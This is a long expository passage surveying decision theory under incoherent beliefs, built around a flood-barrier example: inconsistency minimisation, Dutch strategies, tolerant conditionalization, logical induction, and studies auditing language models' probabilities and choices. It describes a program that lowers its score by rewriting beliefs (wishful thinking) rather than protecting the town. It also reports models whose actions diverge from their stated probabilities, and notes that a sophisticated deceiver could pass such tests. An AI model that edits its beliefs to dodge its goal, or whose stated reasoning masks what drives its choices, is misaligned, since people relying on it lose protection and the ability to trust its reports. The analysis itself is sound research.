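Richardson, Samiei and colleagues observe that a program can remove a conflict between its goal, its beliefs and its act by changing any of the three. Changing the act is the usual idea of rational choice, changing the goal amounts to becoming content with whatever happens, and changing the beliefs is wishful thinking. The table shows the lowest score that each kind of change allows when the weight is 0.2 and costs can't be negative.

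| What the program may change | What it does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the act, with the flood probability held at 0.396 | Builds | 0.823 |
| The act and the compromise between the reports | Lowers the flood probability to 0.194 and does not build | 0.618 |
| The act and the cost of a flood | Decides that floods cost nothing and does not build | 0.043 |
| The act and the reports themselves | Rewrites both reports to rule out a flood and does not build | 0 |

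The remaining inconsistency falls as the program gains freedom, but only the choice in the first row protects anyone from the river. A designer who judged the program by that measure would prefer the last row.

Richardson, Samiei and colleagues reject wishful thinking because it may create more inconsistency later, when the facts arrive. That is a reasonable deterrent for a program that makes many decisions and keeps meeting the consequences. It is weak for a planner with one season ahead, because by the time a flood corrects the belief, it is too late to build. A planner who lowered the probability of a flood from 0.396 to 0.194 would be more surprised by a flood and less surprised by a dry season. Under the original probability, the expected extra surprise is 0.108 nats, about half of the 0.205 nats of inconsistency that the program avoids now by not building.

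A designer has to rule out wishful thinking explicitly, and holding the reports fixed isn't enough. In the second row the program leaves both reports unchanged but picks a convenient compromise between them, which the definition of inconsistency allows. Infinite confidence would prevent this with a single report, but with two that disagree it makes every act's score infinite. The planner can instead find the compromise, 0.396, without the goal, hold it fixed, and then vary only the act. In the terms of Local Inconsistency Resolution, the program would alternate between attending to the evidence while it controls its beliefs and attending to the goal while it controls only its act. Minimising inconsistency then gives the same answer as repairing the judgements by geometric averaging and choosing in the ordinary way.

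The program's choice also depends on how the designer divides the problem into variables. Proposition 7 treats the table of what each act leads to as certain, so only the belief about the state can change. If the designer records the flood as part of the outcome of not building, with a fixed probability of 0.396, the program can't change that probability and builds at any weight. With the flood recorded as a state instead, the program with weight 0.2 doesn't build.

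Minimising inconsistency can shift beliefs in convenient directions even when the optimiser has no goal. Suppose one expert puts the probability of a flood given a storm at 0.05, another puts it at 0.95, and a third report puts the probability of a storm at 0.5, all with confidence 1. The inconsistency score weights the experts' disagreement by the probability of a storm, so the best compromise lowers that probability to 0.16, even though disagreement about what storms do is no evidence that storms are rare.

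An analyst can at least look for this. Richardson, Samiei and colleagues hope that systems which resolve conflicts among explicit beliefs will be easier to interpret, and perhaps safer, than systems that rigidly pursue a fixed goal. The barrier example gives some support to the hope about interpretability, since anyone who prints the flood probability behind each score will see 0.396 for one act and 0.194 for the other. It gives less support to the hope about safety, because the program reached the worse decision by resolving conflicts exactly as instructed.

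### Where the confidences come from

Even with a weight near zero, the choice depends on the confidence given to each report. If the report of 0.3 has more than about 1.12 times the confidence of the other, the compromise falls below 0.39 and the planner shouldn't build. Richardson, Samiei and colleagues suggest interpreting confidence as the effective number of independent reports behind a judgement. This helps, but a copied report would inflate the confidence, just as it distorts a repair.

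*Learning with Confidence* (2025), a paper about how far an observation should move a belief, illustrates how little a number means without a rule for using it. The paper treats confidence as trust in an observation, which is different from the observation's probability. One natural rule mixes the old belief with the fully updated one, giving the updated belief a weight equal to the confidence. Another is Dempster's rule, from a theory of evidence developed by Glenn Shafer. Suppose the planner gives a flood a probability of 0.3, then hears with confidence 0.5 that one is coming. The first rule raises the probability to 0.65 and the second to 0.46. The two rules agree at full confidence, so the intuition of going "halfway" to the full update doesn't determine what 0.5 should mean.

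The weight on the goal is even harder to justify. Counting independent reports gives some idea of what a confidence of 2 in the flood probability means, but we have no similar way to count support for the preference against floods. The weight matters less as evidence accumulates, because the rule depends only on the ratio of this weight to the total confidence in the reports. With the weight at 0.2, however, the program would build the barrier only once the planner had more than 42 reports, evenly divided between 0.3 and 0.5.

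### Reversing the optimism

The optimism arises because the same optimiser chooses both the act and the belief to lower one score. A cautious program would need an opponent that chooses the belief to make each act look bad and is penalised for departing from the reports. With the weight at 0.2, such an opponent would raise the flood probability to 0.64 when the planner considered not building. The planner would then treat not building as costing 5.19 and pay up to that amount for a barrier.

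Richardson, Samiei and colleagues suspect that their procedure can produce worst-case rules of this kind. It already reproduces the training of generative adversarial networks by alternating between two settings of attention and control. In that training, one program makes fake images and another tries to detect them. A worst-case rule would probably also need two settings, one for each player, but they leave that to later work.

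### The cost of finding the score

Finding the inconsistency of two reports takes one line of arithmetic, but the general problem is NP-hard. Richardson, Samiei and colleagues note that a suitable PDG has an inconsistency equal to the logarithm of the number of solutions of a satisfiability problem. Richardson, Halpern and De Sa (2023), in *Inference for Probabilistic Dependency Graphs*, proved that calculating inconsistency is equivalent to inference, which means working out the probability of one variable given another. A program that compares its acts by their inconsistency therefore can't expect to avoid the difficult part of probabilistic reasoning.

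Richardson, Halpern and De Sa also gave the first practical algorithm for both problems. It works well when the graph resembles a tree, meaning that the variables fit into small overlapping clusters that are connected like a tree. The graph's *treewidth* is one less than the size of the largest cluster needed. A chain of river gauges, each depending only on the next one upstream, has a treewidth of 1. If the treewidth stays below a fixed limit, the algorithm's running time grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of variables, so doubling the number of gauges multiplies the time by about 16. The algorithm rewrites the problem as an *exponential conic program*, a type of optimisation problem that commercial software can solve. In tests it was faster and much more reliable than simpler methods.

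For other graphs, the program can work on a small part at a time. Richardson's result about adding judgements implies that leaving arrows out can only lower the inconsistency, so each local score is an underestimate. This can distort comparisons between acts, because the omitted arrows may matter more for one act than for another. Correcting a conflict in one part can also create another elsewhere in the graph. Richardson, Samiei and colleagues don't yet know under what conditions their procedure converges.

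Another problem is that following the gradient reliably leads to the lowest point only if the surface has no other valleys. Richardson, Samiei and colleagues proved that the inconsistency is *convex*, or bowl-shaped, when the adjustable tables are unconditional and meet some mild conditions, as the planner's two reports do. With an adjustable conditional table, such as the probability of a flood in each kind of weather, the inconsistency isn't always convex. It might still be *quasi-convex*, which means that along a straight line between two settings it never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. The researchers conjecture, but haven't proved, that the program reaches the minimum anyway. If they are wrong, a program could stop in a shallow valley and report a conflict that a different adjustment would have removed.

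## Learning and acting while conflicts remain

A planner who leaves a conflict in place, perhaps because settling it would cost more than it could save, still has to respond to news. The standard rule for learning is *conditioning*. When an agent learns that a storm is coming, the new credence in a flood should be

credence in "a flood with a storm" / credence in "a storm".

This gives a single answer if the credences are coherent. Suppose instead that they are the following, which De Bona and Staffel use in a more abstract form:

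| Proposition | Credence |
|---|---|
| A flood with a storm | 0.4 |
| A storm without a flood | 0.4 |
| A storm | 0.9 |

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.4 in a storm with a flood, 0.4 in a storm without a flood, and 0.9 in a storm. The first two should add up to the third, but they fall 0.1 short. If a storm comes, conditioning gives 0.4/0.9, or 0.444, for a flood. It also gives 0.444 for no flood, which would leave 0.556 for a flood. If the agent instead gets the credence in a storm by adding the first two numbers, the result is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. A barrier costing 3.9 is worth building on all three answers, but one costing 4.8 is worth building only on the last two.

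The agent could repair the credences first and then condition. De Bona and Staffel don't rule this out, but they want a test that applies to any update, however the agent arrived at it.

### Updating without adding to the conflict

Their test extends the philosopher David Lewis's argument for conditioning. Suppose a coherent agent has the first two credences above and a credence of 0.8 in a storm. Conditioning on a storm would put the probability of a flood at 0.5, but the agent plans to move to 0.4 if a storm comes. A bettor sells the agent two tickets. One costs 0.40 and pays 1 if there is a flood with a storm. The other costs 0.08 and pays 0.40 if there is no storm. If no storm comes, the agent gets back 0.40 of the 0.48 spent and loses 0.08. If a storm comes, the bettor buys a flood ticket from the agent at the planned price of 0.40, which cancels the first ticket, and the agent again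 loses 0.08. A Dutch book spread over time like this is called a *Dutch strategy*.

An agent with incoherent credences faces a sure loss under any plan, so the existence of a sure loss doesn't distinguish good plans from bad ones. De Bona and Staffel therefore measure how much a plan adds to the loss. They calculate the sure loss from the present credences, with no stake above 1, and then the sure loss when the bettor can also exploit the plan. The difference is the *plan incoherence*. A plan to move to credence q in a flood after a storm is treated as a conditional judgement, so it adds |P(flood with a storm) − q × P(storm)| to the summed deviation from a distribution P. The sure loss is again the smallest sum that any P allows. For the three credences in the table, it is 0.1 before the agent makes any plan. Suppose Jane and Clara both have these credences, and Jane plans to move to 0.5.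 Her plan adds nothing, because it agrees with one of the nearest coherent sets (0.45, 0.45 and 0.9). Clara plans to move to 0.3. The distribution with the smallest sum for her is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, which is 0.1 away from her second credence and 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.13 away from her plan, so her sure loss rises to 0.23.

A plan satisfies *tolerant conditionalization* when it has zero plan incoherence. This happens if the plan results from conditioning one of the nearest coherent sets of credences. If an agent is already coherent, the nearest set is the agent's own credences, so tolerant conditionalization is ordinary conditioning. For Jane and Clara, it allows any answer from 4/9 to 5/9, including all three earlier answers.

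The standard ratio isn't always an acceptable plan. Suppose the agent also has a credence of 0.2 in no storm. There is now only one nearest coherent set of credences, which lowers the credence in a storm to 0.8, and the only acceptable plan is 0.5. Using the standard ratio, 0.4 divided by 0.9, would add 0.044 to the sure loss.

Suppose a planner gives a probability of 0.3 to a flood and 0.5 to no flood. If we measure distance by adding the deviations from these two judgements, every flood probability from 0.3 to 0.5 is equally near to them. An upstream gauge sounds an alarm before 80 per cent of floods and in 40 per cent of seasons without a flood. The planner may condition any of these flood probabilities on the alarm.

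| News from the gauge | Acceptable probabilities of a flood | Choice at 3.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.3 to 0.5 | Undetermined |
| Alarm | 0.46 to 0.67 | Build |
| No alarm | 0.125 to 0.25 | Do not build |

Whatever the gauge shows, the planner will know what to do, but still won't know which of the two original judgements was wrong. News can also make a clear decision unclear. Before the alarm, both probabilities were too low to justify a barrier costing 6, but afterwards the range runs from below 0.6 to above it, so the two judgements no longer lead to the same choice.

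De Bona and Staffel don't present the property as a rule that agents must always follow. If the planner discovers that the 0.5 was a typing error, the planner should correct it, even if doing so increases the sure loss. The property also depends on the incoherence measure. If we divide the loss by the most the bettor can lose, the planner has to normalise to 0.375 before conditioning, and the alarm then raises that to 0.545. The argument also assumes that the agent will learn for certain which of a fixed list of possibilities is true.

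The connection with accuracy is weaker for incoherent agents than for coherent ones. If we hold the incoherent starting credences fixed, no alternative to a coherent plan is more accurate in every world, so accuracy dominance doesn't distinguish Jane's plan from Clara's. De Bona and Staffel suggest asking whether the agent could become more accurate in every world by changing only her present credences and keeping her plan. She always can, as measured by the Brier score, if her plan is to condition the set of coherent credences nearest to her own by squared distance. However, that set may differ from the ones that keep the sure loss lowest, and then she may have to choose between this accuracy guarantee and the lowest sure loss.

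### Today's prediction and tomorrow's

An agent's predictions can also conflict across time. Suppose the planner expects a seasonal forecast next week that is equally likely to be bad or good. After a bad forecast the planner would put the probability of a flood at 0.6, and after a good one at 0.2. The average is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4,

so today's credence should already be 0.4. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, use these numbers to illustrate *Reflection*, the principle that a credence should equal the average of the credences the agent expects to have later. Conditioning always satisfies it. A planner who says 0.3 today violates it, even if each set of credences is coherent on its own day.

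Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, worked out how much such an agent can lose. Let D be the total variation distance between today's prediction and the average future one, which is 0.1 for the planner. If the agent must always hold enough money to cover the contracts it has sold, the largest share of its wealth that a bettor can be sure of taking is

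D / (1 + D) = 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9.1 per cent.

To collect this from a planner with 1 unit of money, the bettor makes three trades, each with a stake of 0.909:

1. Today, the bettor sells the planner tickets on "no flood" at 0.7 each.
2. Also today, the bettor buys from the planner a contract that pays whatever those tickets are worth to the planner after the forecast. Its average value is 0.6 per ticket.
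3. After the forecast, the bettor buys the tickets back at the planner's new price, which is exactly what the planner owes on the contract.

The planner loses 0.1 per ticket, or 0.0909 in total. That leaves 0.909, just enough to cover the contract, so the bettor can't raise the stake.

Violating Reflection may not always be irrational. Zollman and Dorst describe someone who will become certain of heads if a coin lands heads, but will stay at 0.5 if it lands tails. Their average future credence in heads is 0.75, while today's is 0.5. If this happens because the person's opinions are unstable, a bettor can exploit them in all three versions of the betting story that Zollman and Dorst consider. If it happens because the person can't tell what their own credences are, the bettor can't exploit them in at least one version. Zollman and Dorst leave open which notion of coherence suits such a person,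 particularly if they don't reliably act on their credences.

### The incoherence ratio

Reason and colleagues study prediction over time because many programs choose what data to collect by calculating how the new data would change their predictions. Exact conditioning is usually too slow for large models, so most use approximations that don't guarantee coherence over time. The *incoherence ratio* measures the failure. For a single yes-or-no event it is

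(average future prediction − today's prediction)² / variance of the future predictions.

The planner's future predictions of 0.6 and 0.2 have a variance of 0.04, so the ratio is 0.01/0.04 = 0.25. A fifth of the expected squared change (0.01 out of 0.05) is therefore a shift the planner could have made today, and the rest comes from responding to the forecast. For predictions about more than one event, Reason and colleagues replace the plain difference with the *maximum mean discrepancy*, which compares the averages of chosen features of two distributions.

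To estimate the ratio, an analyst draws simulated data from the model's predictions, updates the model on them, records the new prediction, and repeats the process many times. This requires no real outcomes. The ratio depends on the chosen features and on how much data each update adds, so it can rank models only on the same problem. Random noise in the updating procedure lowers the ratio because it increases the variance.

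An estimate slightly above zero doesn't prove that a model is incoherent, so Reason and colleagues add a test in which an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money. In each round, the gambler stakes up to half of their current money on the next update moving the prediction in the same direction as the earlier updates did on average. If the model is coherent, these bets have no expected gain, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The analyst can stop as soon as the money reaches 20 and reject coherence with at most a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If it never reaches 20, the model may still be incoherent in a way the test can't detect.

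### When the conflict reaches the action

Incoherence over time may leave a decision unchanged. A procedure has *action coherence* if it would choose the same act when the average future prediction replaced today's prediction everywhere in the objective.

For example, suppose the planner's credence in a flood is 0.3 and the planner can afford one of two gauges. Gauge A would move the credence to 0.6 or 0.2, and gauge B to 0.45 or 0.15, with equal chances in each case. The planner wants the more informative one. *Entropy* measures uncertainty, and for a credence p it is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). There are three standard ways to calculate how informative a gauge is, and for a coherent agent they are equal:

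| Objective, in nats | Gauge A | Gauge B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's entropy minus the average future entropy | 0.024 | 0.055 | B |
| Entropy of the average future prediction minus the average future entropy | 0.086 | 0.055 | A |
| Average relative entropy from today's prediction to the future ones | 0.109 | 0.055 | A |

The planner's predictions for gauge B average 0.3, so all three objectives agree about it. Its predictions for gauge A average 0.4. If the planner replaces 0.3 with 0.4, the first and third objectives both become the second, which is known as *mutual information*. The planner is therefore not action coherent when using the first. Replacing 0.3 with 0.4 removes the inconsistency, but either number may be closer to the truth, so gauge A isn't necessarily the better purchase.

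Reason and colleagues found the same difference in real procedures. One experiment used a regression model that ignores correlations between its parameters. In each of 100 simulated environments, the model started with 25 data points and chose 100 more, one at a time. With the first objective, it collected worse data than random choice would have. With mutual information, it did almost as well as a model that conditioned exactly, with an average excess loss of 0.008 nats.

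A second experiment compared eight approximate models on classification tasks in 1,000 environments. Using the first objective instead of mutual information led to different data choices in 26 to 80 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, and to worse results on average. The third objective led to different choices from mutual information in only 1 to 20 per cent of decisions, so it may be a good substitute where mutual information is too hard to calculate. In the exact Bayesian comparison, the objectives always led to the same choices.

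Within an environment, the incoherence ratio was a fairly good guide to how much a model's incoherence distorted the first objective (rank correlation 0.73). But it had no correlation with the loss from a disagreement, which depended mainly on how accurate the model was to begin with. Two models had about the same ratio, yet one lost 0.030 nats from a disagreement and the other lost 0.0035.

Accuracy doesn't guarantee coherence either. Versions of one model, TabPFN, made the most accurate predictions on seven of eight sets of real tabular data. On all five classification sets, TabPFN's ratio was at least ten times that of a nearly coherent model that was generally less accurate. A high ratio is therefore a reason to check whether the choice changes under another objective, but an analyst choosing between models should still compare their predictions with real outcomes. All the experiments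 on decisions concerned which data to collect, so the losses may differ for decisions like the one about the barrier.

### Logical induction

Some conflicts come from calculations the agent hasn't finished. Suppose the planner has a flood simulation that would take a year to run. The result follows from the program and its inputs, so coherence requires the planner to be certain of it, as with Fermat's Last Theorem. But the planner can't be certain without running the simulation. Conditioning doesn't help, because it is a way to learn from new evidence about the world, and the planner is missing the result of a computation.

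*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the Dutch book standard to suit such an agent. Each day the agent posts a price between 0 and 1 for a ticket on every statement in a formal language, while a slow process publishes more and more proofs. Computer programs called traders buy and sell at these prices. On each day, a trader's holdings have a value in every world that the published proofs haven't yet ruled out. The trader *exploits* the agent if these values, taken over all days and worlds, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The agent meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

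For example, suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, and a trader buys one ticket a day. Once the proof appears, each new ticket brings a certain profit of 0.5, so the trader's gains grow without limit, even though the early risk was limited. The agent has to stop making this mistake eventually. But a trader who makes 0.2 from prices of 0.3 and 0.5 one day, and never gets another chance, hasn't exploited the agent in this sense.

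If an agent can't solve a certain class of hard problems, losing money to a bettor who can is poor evidence that the agent is irrational. The restriction to efficient traders follows from this principle, which Zollman and Dorst also defend.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet the criterion. On each day n, their construction works as follows:

1. It takes the first n programs from a list that includes every efficient trader.
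2. It makes copies of each trader with different budgets, and scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget.
3. It combines all the copies into one large trader, with smaller weights for traders further down the list and for larger budgets.
4. It searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ in any world.

Such prices exist because each trader's orders must change continuously with the prices. If a trader is buying a ticket, raising the price can make it stop. At worst the price reaches 1, where buying can't bring a profit. Without continuity, there might be no suitable price. For example, a trader could buy a ticket on "the price of this ticket is below 0.5 today" whenever the price was below 0.5 and sell it otherwise, and it would make a profit either way.

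The combined trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 in total. If any single trader could gain without limit, the combined trader could too, because the budgets and weights keep the others' total losses small. So no efficient trader exploits the prices.

If an agent meets the criterion, the price of every statement settles in the long run, since a trader could otherwise buy low and sell high for ever, and the settled prices are coherent. The agent also learns some patterns long before it can prove them. Suppose simulation number n must end in exactly one of "flood" and "no flood", and takes far longer than n days to run. The two prices on day n will still approach a total of 1 as n grows. If no efficient method can predict the results and 30 per cent of them are floods, the price of "flood" will approach 0.3. Reflection also holds in the long run, because today's price approaches the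 price that the agent expects to post later.

None of this restricts the prices on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the sequence would still meet the criterion if someone changed every price on the twenty-third day to 0. They also acknowledge that their program is extremely slow and that nobody can compute in general how long its prices take to become reasonable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory lacks estimates of how much computation such a reasoner needs for various tasks. A planner therefore has no guarantee that the prices will be nearly coherent by the wet season.

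### Judging choices by their record

Logical induction produces credences, but choosing acts requires another theory. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) point out in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that an agent can't simply maximise expected utility with these credences, because it needs to know what would happen if it chose differently. Having the agent occasionally act at random would help, but they don't think rationality should require it.

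Their alternative is to judge an agent by its choices and the rewards that follow. The agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each one it picks an option, estimates its reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and then receives the actual reward. It also has a list of *hypotheses*, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two requirements:

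- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must test it by following its recommendation. The total of (reward − promise) over those tests must fall without limit. Otherwise the agent may reject the hypothesis only finitely many times.

Suppose the planner must decide every season whether to build a new barrier. On a scale where a cost of 0 earns 1 and a cost of 10 earns 0, building always earns 0.61. If floods come unpredictably in 30 per cent of seasons, not building earns 0.7 on average. The hypothesis "build, and expect 0.61" is always right, so the planner's estimate must eventually reach at least 0.61. The planner also can't go on rejecting the hypothesis "don't build, and expect 0.69", or the same hypothesis with any other figure below 0.7, because not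 building earns more than that on average. The planner's estimate must therefore approach at least 0.7, and by the first requirement the rewards must keep up with it. They can do so only if the planner doesn't build in nearly every season.

If floods came in half of all seasons instead, the second hypothesis would fall short by 0.19 per test on average. The planner could then reject it and would learn to build. The planner doesn't need separate credences in "flood" and "no flood" in either case, so a bettor has nothing to compare. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their requirements would make an agent's estimates coherent.

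Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses before each decision. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays the reward it promised and keeps the reward the agent then receives. If the flood rate is 30 per cent, a hypothesis that promises 0.9 for not building loses 0.2 per season on average, and soon can't afford to win. Small allowances let it bid again occasionally, in case its recommendations improve. The procedure takes slightly more computing time than running the hypotheses on the list, and they proved that such an agent generally can't run in less.

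Suppose one option in each decision guarantees a certain reward, and the agent can efficiently identify that option and how much it guarantees. The agent's average reward will then eventually be at least as high as the average guarantee. An agent that can always refuse a bet will therefore stop losing money to Dutch books in the long run. The theory also works where an agent's choice affects what the options are worth. In one example, the first option pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every consequence of its own program would contradict itself, because whichever option it expected to take, the other would be better. The agent of Oesterheld and colleagues learns to take the 0.5, because the second option pays nothing whenever the agent tries it.

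The theory includes only the reward from the present decision, so it would leave out most of the benefit of a barrier that lasts ten seasons unless the barrier were treated as a single decision.

### What the planner can use this season

These theories differ most in how much they require of a single decision.

| Approach | What the planner needs | What it implies for one season |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerant conditionalization | A planned response to each possible piece of news | After the alarm, use a probability from 0.46 to 0.67, so build |
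| Coherence over time | A way to simulate the news and the response to it | Check whether the average future credence would change the choice |
| Logical induction | Unlimited time | Nothing |
| Bounded inductive rationality | The same kind of decision, repeated for ever | Nothing |

With the wet season approaching, tolerant conditionalization is the most useful of the four approaches. It works with the planner's existing numbers and shows whether the news has settled the choice. The second approach checks the planner's own forecasting and can be worth doing before paying for a gauge.

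The other two theories are more useful to someone designing a program that will make thousands of similar decisions, but their guarantees concern only the long run and can hold despite any finite number of disasters along the way. For the planner, testing the hypothesis "don't build" means leaving a town unprotected for a season. An office that wants to learn this way should run its tests on rivers where a flood would do little damage, as long as those rivers flood for the same reasons as the dangerous ones.

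## Auditing the probabilities and choices of language models

Programs often query a language model for each probability in a separate session, so the model has no record of its earlier answers. An auditor can use the linear program described earlier to check whether those answers conflict with one another, without knowing how any of the events turned out.

### Fourteen questions about one stock

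Andrews and Sarkar audited forecasts of stock returns. They chose 100 stock-days (a stock on a particular date) and gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at zero and at one standard deviation on either side. These ranges combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones. Across all their experiments, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

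The earlier example, in which two ranges were assigned probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 but their combination 0.8167, came from this study. Its sure profit of 0.011 per unit staked was unusually high for the study's main model, GPT-OSS-120B. The average profit for that model was about 0.002, and the profit reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days.

GPT-OSS-120B was also the most coherent of the 15 models. The least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed an average sure profit of 0.199, almost a hundred times as much as GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy varied far less, with average Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216 per event. The more coherent models were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), although some may have seen the outcomes in training. Differences in coherence were also easier to detect, as 101 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in sure profit and only 32 in Brier score.

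Closely connected questions produced more conflict. Adding questions can never lower this score, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared lists of equal length. In the more connected lists, several events added up exactly to another event on the list. The average profit on those lists was higher by 0.0010 for questions about two stocks and 0.0021 for questions about two days.

Small changes to the prompt also affected how coherent the answers were. Some irrelevant notes from the user raised the profit about tenfold. The largest increases came from notes that mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent or said the user felt optimistic. A mention of having had coffee that morning also raised it. Naming the company, adding a news headline or prescribing a forecasting procedure made the answers less coherent too. Listing how often past returns had fallen in each range made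 them more coherent.

When Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions in one session, the profit fell to about the level that rounding would cause. GPT-OSS-120B can therefore answer these questions coherently when it sees them together, but most users will ask only one. The prompt experiments used only this model, and all the questions were about stock returns, so other models or subjects could produce a different ranking.

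### Different ways to ask for the same probability

The result also depends on how the auditor obtains a probability. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, such as "supports", "contradicts" or "neither" for the relation between two sentences. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied and whether it didn't.

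They obtained Qwen's probabilities by reading those it assigned to "yes" and "no" as the next word of its answer, and separately by asking it to write its probabilities out.

| Source of the probabilities | Average distance of the total from 1 | Both answers on the same side of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 6.7% |
| Qwen, next word | 0.293 | 41.7% |
| Qwen, written out | 0.122 | 11.9% |

In the cases counted in the last column, a program that accepts any statement with a probability above 0.5 would accept both a statement and its negation, or reject both. On average, Qwen's next-word totals fall 0.26 short of 1, while its written totals exceed 1 by 0.05. An auditor should therefore test the method that the deployed program uses.

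Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, examined another design choice: whether to ask for a decision all at once or in steps. For example, a model can pick one of 150 kinds of customer request directly, or it can first give a probability to each of ten broad subjects and then to each kind of request within a subject. Multiplying the probabilities from the two steps should give the same result as the direct question.

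On one set of customer requests, working in steps lowered the accuracy of one model, Jev, by 22.9 percentage points and raised that of another, Laya, by 21.3. When a model's answers with and without steps conflict, only the correct labels can show which route is better. On another set, working in steps raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 points but made its confidence a worse guide to how often it was right.

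### Coherent answers and calibrated answers

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as the forecasts imply, so that 30 per cent of the events given a probability of 0.3 occur. Calibration is easy to confuse with coherence, but *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) gives examples of each without the other.

A model's answers can be perfectly coherent and still badly miscalibrated. Suppose that every season it assigns a probability of 0.9 to a flood and 0.1 to no flood, but the river floods in only 30 per cent of seasons. Checking for Dutch books will not reveal the error.

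Calibrated answers can also conflict every time. Suppose a river floods in half of all seasons. A model gives "flood" a probability of 1 in the seasons when the river floods and 0 in the rest, but always gives "no flood" 0.5. Both sets of answers are calibrated, since half of the seasons do pass without a flood. Yet the two answers for each season add up to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1.

An auditor can still prove some miscalibration from conflicting answers by looking at many of them together, even without knowing the outcomes. Suppose a model's probabilities over many seasons average 0.3 for a flood and 0.5 for no flood. The true frequencies must add up to 1, but these averages add up to 0.8, so they are wrong by at least 0.2 in total, or an average of 0.1 per question.

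Conflicts in opposite directions cancel in such averages, so Kato also uses the individual answers. In this example, adapted to floods, each row describes a quarter of the seasons:

| Probability of a flood | Probability of no flood |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 |

Each column averages 0.5, so the averages are coherent. But if the answer 0 is calibrated, no season in the third row has a flood, and the model should have given "no flood" a probability of 1 there instead of 0.75. The two columns can't both be calibrated. Kato proved that the calibration error, averaged over the two questions, is at least 1/16 whichever seasons had floods. The average distance of these answers from coherence is 3/16, so an auditor who reported that distance as the calibration error would claim three times the error that can be proved from the answers.

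In general, Kato finds a minimum for the calibration error by imagining a bettor who sets each question's stake using only the model's answer to it. The bettor doesn't know the outcomes, so Kato judges each set of bets by its worst possible result. If the average profit is still positive, the calibration error is at least as large as that profit. The best bound of this kind can jump from zero to above 1/4 after a tiny change in the answers. Kato therefore limits how quickly the stakes can change as an answer changes, which gives a lower but more stable bound.

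Kato applied this version to four predictors, including Jev, on two public sets of classification problems. One of the eight combinations didn't meet the preset criterion for continuing after a pilot. The other seven gave positive lower bounds on average miscalibration, from 0.029 to 0.194. Kato obtained these bounds without using the correct labels.

A bound of zero would only have meant that the answers didn't prove any miscalibration. A positive bound applies to the questions as a group, so it doesn't show which one the model answers badly. As with a repair, entering a wrong logical relation can spoil the result, here by making a well-calibrated model appear miscalibrated.

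### Whether models act on their stated probabilities

A model might give a flood a probability of 0.3 and then recommend a barrier that is worth building only if the probability is above 0.39. It might have relied on a different probability when it chose, or it might treat floods as worse than the stated costs imply. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests that don't require knowing what a model is trying to achieve.

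Researchers asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate session, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. If the stated probability reflects everything the model used to judge whether the patient had the condition, someone who knows that probability shouldn't be able to predict the true diagnosis any better by also learning the model's choice. And as the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift from ruling the condition out towards diagnosing it.

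The researchers tested GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four medical tasks, with 200 patients per task and five repetitions. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the model's choices contained information about the diagnosis that its stated probabilities did not. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the diagnosis by about 15 per cent for Llama and by 5 to 6 per cent for the others. The choices clearly moved in the same direction as the stated probability in nine combinations and clearly moved in the opposite direction in only one, Llama's diagnoses of feverish children.

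If a model passes both tests, some nearly rational agent with the stated probabilities would have behaved the same way. This doesn't prove that the model relies on those probabilities, and Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass. The tests also measure something different from coherence, since the models that did best on them did not necessarily give the most coherent probabilities.

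Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether one hidden number could predict a model's answers to many different questions. Their cases came from kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They used 500 cases of each kind and asked 16 questions about each case, 13 about decisions and three about how likely something was.

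They inferred a number z between 0 and 1 for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The probability of choosing an action had to follow the rule

log-odds of the action = α + β × log-odds of z,

where α and β depend on the question and β is positive. A higher z therefore always makes the action more likely. For the most capable models, the predictions put two cases in the right order 80 to 95 per cent of the time, when guessing would achieve 50 per cent. A single stated probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable.

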